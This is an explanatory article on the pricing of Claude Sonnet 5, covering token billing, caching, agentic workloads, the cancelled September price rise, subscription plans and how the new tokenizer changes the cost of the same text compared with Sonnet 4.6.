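# Claude Sonnet 5's pricing and the cost of agentic workloads

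## What is being priced when a model is sold by the token?

Claude Sonnet 5 is a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce new text in response to input. The American company Anthropic released it on 30 June 2026. Anyone can chat with it in Anthropic's apps, and developers can build it into their own software. Anthropic charges developers $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, prices that began as an introductory offer and became permanent in August. Anthropic presents Sonnet 5 as a model for work with many steps, in which it makes plans, uses tools such as web browsers and runs without supervision. The company says it performs close to the level of Opus 4.8, a more expensive model.

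Those two prices are charged per unit of text. Buyers usually want an answer, a repaired program or a finished report, and the amount of text needed to produce one varies enormously from job to job. The cost of using the model therefore depends only partly on its listed prices.

### Tokens, input and output

A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes and that its provider bills for. It can be a word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Longer tokens make processing more efficient, while shorter ones let the model handle rare or unfamiliar words. A component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. This is only a rough guide, because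 the count also depends on the language, the kind of text and the tokenizer, which Anthropic has changed between generations of its models.

Software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The tokens in the request are input tokens, and those the model generates in reply are output tokens. Claude models can reason in writing before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this reasoning is billed as output, so a user who sees a one-line answer may be charged for many more output tokens than that line contains.

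A model's context is everything it has to read in one request: the standing instructions, the definitions of any tools it may use, and the history of the exchange so far. The history is included because the model retains nothing between requests. When someone asks a second question in a chat, the software sends the first question and answer again along with it, and all of that is input. Sonnet 5 accepts a context of up to a million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets no surcharge for long requests on this model, so a request of 900,000 tokens is charged the same rate per token as one of 9,000.

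### Why output costs more than input

On Sonnet 5, an output token costs five times as much as an input token because the hardware processes the two differently. A model handles a request in two phases, called prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

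*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, works through the arithmetic of running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The model's weights, the trillion or so numbers that make it up, fill 500 gigabytes. Fetching them from memory takes the chips about 0.9 milliseconds, and they must do it for every pass through the model. Prefill processes the whole input in one pass, but decode needs a separate pass for each token, so the chips spend much of their time in decode waiting for data.

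Suppose 100 people use the rack at once, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000. Epoch AI's formulas give about 100 milliseconds for all 800,000 input tokens and about 920 milliseconds for the 100,000 output tokens, so each output token takes about seventy times as long as an input token. With 870 people the ratio drops to about twelve, because each fetch of the weights serves all of them. These are idealised figures for one model. Providers also overlap the phases, starting one group's prefill while another group's decode waits on memory, which makes it harder to say what either kind of token costs.

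Energy measurements show an even wider gap. In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) ran two small open models on Nvidia A100 chips and found that, with efficient serving software, an output token took roughly 750 to 850 times as much energy as an input token. However, they ran one request at a time, so the energy used to fetch the weights was not shared among users, and the gap would be smaller in a commercial service.

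Input and output prices differ by much less. The engineer Reiner Pope told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that output usually costs three to five times as much as input, and both took a fivefold difference as a sign that memory traffic limits generation. Pope also argued that competition pushes providers to price close to their costs. That is plausible as a tendency, but it cannot fully explain why Anthropic's ratio is exactly five for every model on its price list, because models that differ so much in price are unlikely to share a single cost ratio. The ratio looks more like a round number chosen by convention, which reflects that output costs more to produce than input but not exactly how much more.

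A token is in any case a unit of account, as Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, point out. Their model of the energy that a batch of requests consumes has a fixed part and a part that grows with the length of the replies:

energy = fixed energy + number of output steps × energy per step

The fixed part covers reading the input and setting up the generation. Longer replies spread it over more tokens, so the average per token falls even though the total rises. In one test, the group sent a small model batches of 16 requests, each with about 4,000 tokens of context, and increased the reply length from 10 tokens to 512. Energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72, while energy for the whole batch rose from 1.19 kilojoules to 5.93.

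### How the bill adds up

Anthropic sorts the tokens in a request into classes, multiplies the number in each class by that class's price, and adds up the results:

cost = (fresh input × input price) + (cache writes × write price) + (cache reads × read price) + (output × output price)

If Sonnet 5 replies with 500 tokens to a request with 1,000 tokens of fresh input (about a page and a half of English), the input costs 1,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.002, and the output costs 500 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.005. The total is $0.007, so a dollar buys a little over 140 such exchanges. Output accounts for a third of the tokens and five sevenths of the cost.

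The two middle terms of the formula are for prompt caching, which stores text the model has already processed so that later requests that begin with the same text can reuse it. Anthropic charges somewhat more than the normal input price to store the text (a cache write) and a small fraction of the normal price each time a request reuses it (a cache read).

Reuse is cheap because the provider can load the stored results of prefill from memory instead of computing them again. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Opus 5.5, whose input and output prices are twice those of Sonnet 5, uses 50,000 input tokens costing $0.20 and 15,000 output tokens costing $0.30. Anthropic charges another $0.08 for hosting the session. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the input cost falls to $0.048 and the total falls from $0.58 to $0.428, while the output cost stays the same. The example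 slightly overstates the saving because it leaves out the charge for writing the text to the cache.

### Agents and turns

A question in a chat, such as what an error message means, ordinarily takes one request and one reply, but Sonnet 5's main selling point is its use as an agent. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note of the same name on Anthropic's article *Building effective agents*, complained that the word "agent" has many definitions and that most people who use it assume everyone shares theirs. Anthropic's article calls a system a workflow if programmers set the sequence of steps in advance, and an agent if the model directs the process and picks the tools as it goes. An agent can be as simple as a model that uses tools in a loop and reads the result of each action before choosing the next.

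One pass of that loop is a turn, which consists of one request to the model and its reply. The software then carries out any action specified in the reply. GitHub's documentation for its Copilot coding tool, *The agent loop*, also treats each pass as exactly one call to the model.

Anthropic illustrates the loop with an example in which a developer's one-sentence prompt, to fix the failing tests for one file, leads to four requests to the model. In the first turn, the model has the software run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and has the tests run again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it reports that it has fixed the bug and requests no further action, which ends the loop.

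Four turns is a short run. Reorganising a whole component and updating its tests can take dozens of actions, and an open-ended instruction such as "improve this codebase" may keep the loop going for a long time unless the developer sets a limit. In a chat, the user decides how many requests to send. With an agent, the number depends on what the model does and finds along the way, so nobody can tell from the instruction how many there will be. In their Anthropic article, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang warn that this autonomy means higher costs. The price of a token is the same in both cases, but an agent uses many more tokens, partly because every turn resends the accumulated history.

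### Where Sonnet stands in Anthropic's range

Anthropic sells its models in four tiers. From least to most expensive, they are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. The table lists each tier's prices per million tokens in November 2026 and its purpose according to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*.

| Model | Input | Output | Purpose of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | Frequent, simple work where speed and cost matter most |
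| Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | Everyday tasks of most kinds |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Business tasks that need a lot of reasoning |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | The hardest problems and long-running agents |

Prices rise unevenly between tiers. Sonnet 5 costs twenty times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, or four times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, where Haiku's higher rates apply. Opus 5.5 costs only twice as much as Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's successor, Sonnet 5.5, has the same input and output prices.

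Anthropic advises against reading the table as a ranking of what a piece of work costs on each model. It tells customers to start with the most capable model they can get, because such a model often finishes in fewer turns and with less reasoning, so the task may cost less despite the higher price per token. For example, a model that costs twice as much per token but needs a third of the tokens does the job for a third less. How often this happens has to be measured, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer because it charges more for the models it recommends. Anthropic notes that the curves accompanying its advice are illustrative and do not plot benchmark data.

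A company's spending also depends on how many tasks its staff and software give the model. In the ABC News report, Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers that spends $200 a month on each, or $4 million a month in total. Wang said no general manager had planned for an expense that large. The total can grow even as the price per token and the cost per task fall, if people find enough new tasks. Price per token, cost per task and total spending are different measures, and a model can be cheap by one and expensive by another.

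## What does Sonnet 5 cost, and what happened to the September increase?

Sonnet 5 still costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens because Anthropic cancelled the 50% increase it had planned for 1 September 2026. Articles from the launch that announce the increase are out of date.

### The introductory offer

When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June, it said the price would be $2 and $10 until 31 August, and $3 and $15 after that. Anthropic lists every earlier Sonnet model from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15, so the increase would have brought Sonnet 5 back to the usual Sonnet price.

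Most launch coverage repeated this schedule. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5* gave both sets of prices with their dates. Engadget's *Anthropic's new Sonnet 5 model is better at the tasks* gave only the September prices and said the model would cost less until then. It also misprinted the input price of Opus 4.8 as $4, when Anthropic charges $5. Anyone who relies on that article today will conclude that input on Sonnet 5 costs 25% less than on Opus 4.8, when it actually costs 60% less.

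In *限时打折引流，Anthropic发布变相涨价版中端模型*, the Chinese journalist Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) called the schedule a disguised price increase. Sonnet 5's new tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens than Sonnet 4.6's does, so at an equal price per token, customers would have paid more for the same text from September. Lü attributed the plan to Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing. Lü argued that investors had begun to judge AI companies by revenue per user and profit margins, and that a mid-priced model was the best way to improve both because Opus was too expensive to sell in volume and Haiku earned little. This was Lü's own analysis, and in August Anthropic cancelled the price increase it was based on.

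### The cancellation

Anthropic announced in a note dated 10 August, at the end of its launch post, that it was making the introductory prices permanent and withdrawing the September ones. It also replaced the prices in the post, so the main text no longer mentions a planned increase. A footnote to the price list confirms that the increase "will not occur".

Anthropic gave no reason in either place, and it did not respond to a request for comment from the trade publication The Stack. The Stack's article *anthropic follows openai with frontier model price cuts* linked the decision to OpenAI's price cuts eleven days earlier. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-tier model, by 20%, to $2 for input and $12 for output. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output.

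These figures make competition with OpenAI a plausible explanation. At $3 and $15, Sonnet 5 would have cost 50% more than Terra for input and 25% more for output. At $2 and $10, it matches Terra on input and costs a sixth less on output. The comparison is approximate because the two companies' tokenizers divide text differently. The pricing of Haiku 5.5, released in October, also supports this explanation. *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026) notes that Anthropic set its price at exactly that of OpenAI's newest Luna model.

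The Stack also mentioned that companies were struggling with large AI budgets and that free open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were improving. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported on launch day that cost concerns were driving some companies and developers to cheaper Chinese models. This pressure may well have contributed, but it already existed on 30 June, when Anthropic still intended to raise the price. OpenAI's cuts came afterwards, so they explain the timing better.

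Falling costs are another possible explanation. OpenAI attributed its price cuts to more efficient software, and if Anthropic had made similar gains, it could have kept the lower price without losing its profit on each token. Anthropic would also get the same revenue from Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 as at $3 and $15 if the lower price led customers to use 50% more tokens, a large increase but one that a company might hope for from agents. All of this is inference, and Anthropic has published nothing that would confirm it or rule it out.

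### The price list

Anthropic's price list for Sonnet 5 gives the price for each term in the cost formula. It has two cache-write prices because customers can choose how long Anthropic stores the text.

| Type of token | Price per million | Multiple of the input price |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $2 | 1 |
| Output | $10 | 5 |
| Cache write, stored for five minutes | $2.50 | 1.25 |
| Cache write, stored for one hour | $4 | 2 |
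| Cache read | $0.20 | 0.1 |

Each cache read resets the cache's expiry timer, so an agent that sends a request every minute or so can keep its history cached for hours at the five-minute price. The one-hour price is for work with longer gaps, such as an agent that waits for a person to approve each step.

Suppose the software sends the same 100,000 tokens of instructions and documents twice. Without caching, this costs $0.40. With the five-minute cache, the first request costs $0.25 and the second $0.02, for a total of $0.27. With the one-hour cache, the total is $0.42, slightly more than without caching. The one-hour cache starts saving money with the third request, when the total is $0.44 with it and $0.60 without caching. Sonnet 5 caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*.

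Customers who can wait for their results pay half price for input and output through a service that processes requests in batches.

### Extra charges

Anthropic normally processes requests wherever it has capacity. Customers who need processing in the United States pay 10% more for every type of token, which raises Sonnet 5's price to $2.20 for input and $11 for output. Amazon and Google resell Claude models through their own cloud services at prices they set themselves, and they also charge 10% extra to keep requests within a chosen region.

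Some tools also cost extra. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, and does not charge for failed searches. One cent also buys 5,000 input tokens or 1,000 output tokens on Sonnet 5, so the fee is noticeable for an agent that searches often and writes little. The customer also pays for the search results as input, both when they arrive and whenever the software resends them in later turns.

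Retrieving a page is free if the agent already has its address, but the page's text is still billed as input. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which costs about half a cent to read on Sonnet 5. A research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens by the same estimate and costs about 25 cents, as much as 25 searches.

An agent may also need to run programs it has written. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month to do this on its servers, then charges five cents an hour. It waives this charge when the request also includes its current web search or retrieval tools. The eight-cent hosting charge in Anthropic's coding example is also hourly and applies only while the agent is running.

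Long requests carry no surcharge, so filling Sonnet 5's entire context with fresh input costs $2. That is a lot for one request, and an agent may make dozens.

### The release of Sonnet 5.5

Sonnet 5 was Anthropic's newest Sonnet model for three months. On 28 September, Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 at the same prices, including $0.20 for cache reads. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the company said that Sonnet 5.5 usually needs far fewer tokens for the same work and cost up to 30% less per task in Anthropic's own tests. It also said that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming and system tasks done with typed commands, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5.

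On 7 October, nine days after the release, Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10 but left it at $0.20 on Sonnet 5. The company said in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) that the cut made Sonnet 5.5 about 20% cheaper for most agentic work.

If halving the price of cache reads lowers a typical agent's whole bill by 20%, cache reads must have made up about 40% of that bill before the cut. Of every dollar the agent spent on Sonnet 5.5, about 40 cents would have gone on cache reads, enough for two million tokens. The same 40 cents would have bought 40,000 tokens of output.

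Sonnet 5.5 uses the same tokenizer as Sonnet 5, so a given text has the same number of tokens on both, and Sonnet 5 is no cheaper on any price in the table above. If both of Anthropic's estimates hold for the same job, Sonnet 5.5 could cost up to 44% less (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56).

Switching does require some work. Sonnet 5.5 returns an error for certain settings that Sonnet 5 accepts, including one that forces the model to use a particular tool. It also declines requests in more categories, and its effort levels do not exactly match Sonnet 5's. A company with a working product may have reason to stay on Sonnet 5 for a while, even though Sonnet 5 is no cheaper per token.

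### Comparison with other Claude models

The table shows Anthropic's prices per million tokens on 25 November 2026.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.05 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $0.30 |
| Sonnet 5 | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
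| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |

Sonnet 5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6, though its new tokenizer offsets much of that saving. Its price advantage over Opus has shrunk. At launch it cost 60% less than Opus 4.8, but it now costs 50% less than the newest Opus model, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September at a price 20% below that of Opus 5. If the September increase had gone ahead, Sonnet 5 would cost only 25% less than Opus 5.5.

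The difference is smaller still for an agent, because Anthropic has cut the price of cache reads more than other prices on its expensive models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that cache reads fell from $0.50 on Opus 5 to $0.20 on Opus 5.5, a cut of 60%. Fable 5.2, released in November, has the same cache-read price. Reading cached text therefore costs the same on Sonnet 5 as on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, whose other prices are two and four times as high.

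Late in an agent's work, a single turn might read 100,000 tokens of history from the cache, write 1,000 new tokens to the cache for five minutes, and generate 500 tokens of output. On Sonnet 5, that turn costs 2.75 cents, with 2 cents for the cache read, 0.25 cents for the cache write and 0.5 cents for the output. The same turn costs 1.75 cents on Sonnet 5.5, 3.5 cents on Opus 5.5 (27% more than on Sonnet 5) and 5 cents on Fable 5.2. These ratios change with the length of the history and the amount of output. For a turn that generates a lot of text, Opus 5.5 would cost closer to twice as much as Sonnet 5.

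Haiku 5.5 is much cheaper than Sonnet 5, and Anthropic reports that it scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, nearly four times Sonnet 5's score. A single benchmark does not show that Haiku 5.5 is better at other work, and Anthropic still recommends Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 for complex programming. But Sonnet 5 is no longer the obvious choice for a developer who wants an inexpensive agent.

The main complication with Haiku 5.5's pricing is that prompts above 100,000 tokens cost five times as much per token. Anthropic says about 90% of requests to the previous Haiku model were within that limit, so most users will pay the lower rate. An agent is more likely to exceed the limit because its history keeps growing and cached text counts towards the total. Once it does, every further request is charged at the higher rate. In the blog post *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) judged OpenAI's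 GPT-6 Luna a much better deal for prompts above 100,000 tokens. Luna's price rises only at 272,000 tokens, to $0.20 for input and $0.75 for output.

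## Which Claude plans include Sonnet 5, and who pays by the token?

Every Claude plan included Sonnet 5 when Anthropic released it. Developers who use the API and organisations on the current Enterprise plan pay for each token. Everyone else pays a fixed fee, or nothing, for limited use, and pays by the token only if they buy more after reaching the limit.

### Default models

On launch day, Sonnet 5 became the default model on the Free and Pro plans, and Anthropic also offered it to Max, Team and Enterprise customers. The Free plan doesn't include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), Sonnet 5 became the default on Pro, on the cheaper of the two Team seats and on Enterprise "subscription seats", as opposed to pay-as-you-go ones.

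In Claude Code, the default model for customers who paid by the token was more expensive than Sonnet 5. *Claude Code Models*, a guide on Fast.io, lists Opus 4.8 as the default for API users and pay-as-you-go Enterprise organisations at the end of June. Morph's *Claude Code Models*, a later guide from a software vendor, lists Opus 5 for the same groups. Both Opus models cost two and a half times as much per token as Sonnet 5. A company that wanted the lower price had to select Sonnet 5, either user by user or through a setting that lets administrators pick a default for the whole organisation.

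ITmedia NEWS reported in *Anthropic、「Claude Sonnet 5.5」公開 料金据え置きで30％以上高速化、タスク当たりコスト最大3割減* (2026) that Sonnet 5.5 reached all plans on its release in September. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude Sonnet 5.5* that it is now the model on the Free plan. Anthropic's plan comparison lists Sonnet for every plan without a version number. Sonnet 5.5 has probably become the default on Pro and on standard Team seats too, since Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 there in the same way. Opus 5.5 has probably replaced Opus 5 as the Claude Code default for the other groups.

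### Prices and allowances

ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a page that tracks changes to Anthropic's prices, recorded the cost of each plan on 22 August 2026. Most of its figures match Anthropic's own pages. Anthropic still lists Pro at $20 a month, *What is the Max plan?* lists Max at $100, and *Updates to Claude Team* (2026) gives the same Team prices. Anthropic's help pages describe the Enterprise seat fee without stating the amount, so they don't confirm ChangeRadar's figure of $20.

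In August, Max came in two sizes. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported at the end of October that Anthropic was renaming the $200 size to Ultra. Prices and weekly allowances stayed the same.

| Plan | Monthly price | Included use | Who pays for heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited, per five hours and per week | Nobody; the user waits |
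| Pro | $20, or $200 for a year | The base allowance, per five hours and per week | The subscriber, through optional credits |
| Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | The subscriber, through optional credits |
| Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro per week; no five-hour limit for verified accounts | The subscriber, through optional credits |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | 1.25 times Pro per five hours, plus a weekly limit | The organisation, if it turns credits on |
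| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | 5 times a standard seat | The organisation, if it turns credits on |
| Enterprise, self-serve | $20 plus usage | None | The organisation, from the first token |

On the three paid individual plans, the weekly allowance is proportional to the monthly price. Max costs five times as much as Pro and includes five times as much weekly use, and Ultra costs ten times as much as Pro for ten times the use. Max and Ultra subscribers therefore get no volume discount on their weekly allowance, and Pro subscribers who pay annually get slightly more use per dollar than either.

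Max and Ultra subscribers also get a monthly API credit equal to their subscription fee. The $100 credit on Max would buy 50 million input tokens or 10 million output tokens on Sonnet 5. Customers cannot spend these credits in Claude Code or the Claude apps, so the credits are worth their full amount only to someone who would have bought that much API use anyway. Team customers get a shared credit. In an example from Anthropic, a team with three standard and two premium seats gets $260 a month, and another premium seat adds $100, which implies $20 for each standard seat. The total cannot exceed $500, so a team with five premium seats gets no more credit for adding a sixth.

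Anthropic states the plans' allowances as multiples of one another and does not give them in tokens. The number of messages the Pro allowance covers depends on message length, attached files, conversation length and the model used.

### Flat fees and metered use

Suppose a new model needs twice as many tokens as the old one for the same job. A Pro subscriber still pays $20 a month, but if the allowance stays the same size, it runs out after about half as many jobs. An Enterprise customer can keep working but pays twice as much for each job. Anthropic bears the extra cost of a heavy user on a flat fee until that person reaches the limit, while a customer on metered billing pays all of the extra cost.

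A change in the price per token also affects the two groups differently. If an organisation has 100 Enterprise seats and each person uses 20 million fresh input tokens and 2 million output tokens of Sonnet 5 a month, that usage costs $60 per person at the current price. With the $20 seat fee, the organisation pays $8,000 a month. At the price Anthropic had planned for September, usage would have cost $90 per person and the total would have been $11,000. Anthropic cancelled the increase, which would have raised this organisation's bill by $3,000 a month, or 37.5%. That is less than the 50% rise in token prices because the seat fee would not have changed.

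A Pro subscriber would have paid $20 in September whether or not the token price rose. Anthropic could have responded to a higher token price by letting Sonnet 5 use up the allowance faster, since it reserves the right to restrict use by model. But it sets the limits at its own discretion, so they don't have to follow token prices and can change even when those prices stay the same. Subscribers would have paid the increase directly only for use beyond their allowance, which Anthropic sells at API prices.

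### How the Enterprise plan became metered

Enterprise once worked much like Team, with standard and premium seats sold for a flat monthly fee that included a usage allowance. Anthropic then began to charge separately for usage and offered one seat for chat and another that added Claude Code. Later it merged these into a single seat that gives access to everything but includes no usage. In June, the journalist Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦, 2026) wrote in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* that Anthropic had introduced the combination of seat fee and usage charge earlier in the year.

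New customers can buy only the single seat. Existing customers keep their old terms until their contract renews and then move to the single seat automatically, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* Two Enterprise customers may therefore still pay in different ways, one with an allowance and the other by the token.

Organisations can buy the Enterprise plan online or through Anthropic's sales staff. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* gives a minimum of 20 seats for online purchases and 50 for purchases through sales staff. At $20 per seat per month, the smallest online contract costs $4,800 a year before token charges. The customer pays that sum in advance and cannot drop seats during the year.

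With annual billing, a standard Team seat costs the same $20 and includes a usage allowance. Enterprise customers pay more overall, but they get security and administrative features, such as audit logs, and have no usage limits. Anthropic restricts Team plans to 150 seats, so a new customer that needs more on one plan has to choose Enterprise and can no longer get a flat fee.

Microsoft has adopted similar billing for Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work that relies mainly on Anthropic's models. It requires a licence costing at least $30 a month, and Microsoft charges for usage on top, as Zhang reported. Buyers who switch to it from Anthropic's Enterprise plan would still pay more as their usage grows.

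### The higher rate limits at launch

A rate limit caps how much a customer can use in a given period. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it raised the rate limits in its chat app, Claude Code, Cowork (its agent for office tasks) and the API because Sonnet 5 uses more tokens at higher effort levels. The effort level is a setting, from low to max, that controls how much the model thinks and does before it finishes. Without the increase, subscribers who chose a high level would have reached their limits sooner.

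Subscribers could do more work than before only if their allowance grew by a larger percentage than the tokens needed per task. If a task takes 40% more tokens and the allowance also grows by 40%, they can complete the same number of tasks. A higher limit lets customers who pay by the token run more work at once, and so spend money faster, but it does not lower their prices.

In August, ChangeRadar listed maximum API limits for Sonnet 5 of 1,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute, though Anthropic varies its limits with an account's history. Cache reads do not count towards the input limit. If each turn an agent takes reads 100,000 tokens of history from the cache, adds 1,000 new input tokens and generates 500 output tokens, an account's agents could take 800 turns a minute between them before reaching the output limit. Without caching, they would reach the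 input limit after about 20 turns.

Those 800 turns would cost $22 a minute, or $1,320 an hour. A rate limit therefore gives a company little protection against a large bill. Anthropic separately caps monthly spending on API accounts. ChangeRadar put these caps at $500 to $200,000, depending on the account's tier, with custom caps for some customers.

### What happens at a limit

Free plan users who reach a limit have to either upgrade to a paid plan or wait for the limit to reset. Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers can also wait. The short limit resets every five hours, and the weekly limit resets at a fixed time Anthropic assigns to each account.

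Their alternative is to buy usage credits, which Anthropic used to call extra usage. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that once a subscriber has turned them on, work continues past the limit at API prices until the credits run out or spending reaches a monthly cap, which the subscriber can set or remove. Another setting automatically buys more credits when the balance runs low. With that setting on and no cap, the subscriber's extra charges for the rest of the week depend on usage and have no upper limit.

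Pro, Max and Team customers can get a discount by buying credits in advance. Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* lists $50 of credit for $45, $250 for $200 and $1,000 for $700. With the largest bundle, Sonnet 5 effectively costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $7 per million output tokens, less than the standard API prices that Enterprise customers pay. However, Anthropic does not normally refund credits, and those bought from 7 December 2026 generally expire after a year. The discount is therefore worthwhile only for customers who are sure to use most of the bundle.

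To make credits last, Anthropic recommends starting a new conversation for each new topic and using Haiku or the newest Sonnet for most tasks, although its general advice is to start with the most capable model.

On a Team plan, the organisation's owners decide whether to buy usage credits and can set monthly caps for the whole organisation and for each member, as Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* describes. If they leave credits off, members who reach their limit have to wait. The last request can exceed a cap because Anthropic checks the balance before each request but counts the tokens afterwards. The excess can be $2 or more if that request fills Sonnet 5's whole context with fresh input.

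Enterprise customers on the current plan have no usage allowance. Organisations that bought the plan online pay for usage in advance from a shared balance. When it reaches zero, Claude stops working for everyone in the organisation until someone with billing rights buys more, so one person's badly supervised agent can halt everyone's work. Organisations that bought through sales staff receive a monthly invoice, so one heavy user cannot block colleagues, but the invoice has no limit unless an administrator sets a cap.

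Administrators on both versions can cap spending for the organisation and for individuals, and whichever cap a person reaches first applies. Anthropic also shows administrators how many people a cap is currently blocking, how many are close to one, and how many working days people have lost to caps that month. A high count of lost days can make a cap look harmful even if the blocked work was not worth paying for, and Anthropic earns more when administrators raise the caps.

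## Is the same text cheaper on Sonnet 5 than on Sonnet 4.6?

The same text usually costs about 13% less on Sonnet 5 than on Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic charges a third less per token, but Sonnet 5's new tokenizer turns a given text into about 30% more tokens. Unlike Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 also reasons before it answers by default, and the cost of that reasoning can wipe out the rest of the saving unless the developer turns it off.

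### How a tokenizer affects the bill

A tokenizer splits text into fragments, called tokens, from a fixed list. A common word is usually on the list as a whole, while a rarer word has to be split into several tokens. Two tokenizers with different lists can therefore split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Here is how two hypothetical tokenizers might split "Unpaid invoices accumulate quickly."

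- Tokenizer A: Un · paid · invoices · accumulate · quickly · . (6 tokens)
- Tokenizer B: Un · paid · invo · ices · accum · ulate · quickly · . (8 tokens)

At $3 per million input tokens, the sentence costs 18 millionths of a dollar with tokenizer A and 24 millionths with tokenizer B. If the provider using tokenizer B cuts its price to $2, the sentence costs 16 millionths, which is 11% less than with tokenizer A, although the price per token is 33% lower.

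Customers cannot use the old tokenizer with the new model, because a model learns during training to work with one tokenizer's tokens. Anthropic says the new tokenizer contributes to better performance on a wide range of tasks, but it does not say by how much.

### The price of the same text

Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text, depending on the content. Text that came to a million input tokens on Sonnet 4.6 cost $3. On Sonnet 5, the same text comes to about 1.3 million tokens and costs $2.60, or 13% less. At the price of $3 per million tokens that Anthropic had planned for September, it would have cost $3.90, or 30% more than on Sonnet 4.6.

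The saving is the same for output and for cached text, because Anthropic charges a third less on Sonnet 5 for every type of token:

cost on Sonnet 5 ÷ cost on Sonnet 4.6 = token ratio × ⅔

The token ratio is a text's token count on Sonnet 5 divided by its token count on Sonnet 4.6. The same text is cheaper on Sonnet 5 as long as this ratio is below 1.5.

In a note to its launch post, Anthropic also put the ratio at roughly 1.0 to 1.35, depending on the type of content (quoted in MCP.Directory's *Claude Sonnet 5, Explained*). Willison (2026), in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, tested this on launch day by counting the tokens in three translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in a long Python file. The last two columns of the table apply the two sets of prices to Willison's counts.

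| Text | Tokens on Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens on Sonnet 5 | Token ratio | Change in cost at current prices | Change in cost at the cancelled prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration in English | 2,356 | 3,341 | 1.42 | −5% | +42% |
| Declaration in Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | 1.33 | −11% | +33% |
| Declaration in Mandarin | 3,334 | 3,360 | 1.01 | −33% | +1% |
| Python code | 44,014 | 56,113 | 1.27 | −15% | +27% |

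A company that works in Mandarin gets almost the whole price cut, while one that works in English may get very little of it. The English ratio is above Anthropic's range. It comes from a single formal document, which may not be typical of English prose, but other tests gave similar results.

Those tests used Opus 4.7, the first generally available Claude model with the new tokenizer. Willison's counts for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 differ by five or six tokens per document, whether the document has 3,000 tokens or 56,000. This small, constant difference probably comes from something added to every request. According to Anthropic's price list, all models from Claude 4.7 onwards use the newer tokenizer. Measurements of text on Opus 4.7 should therefore hold for Sonnet 5.

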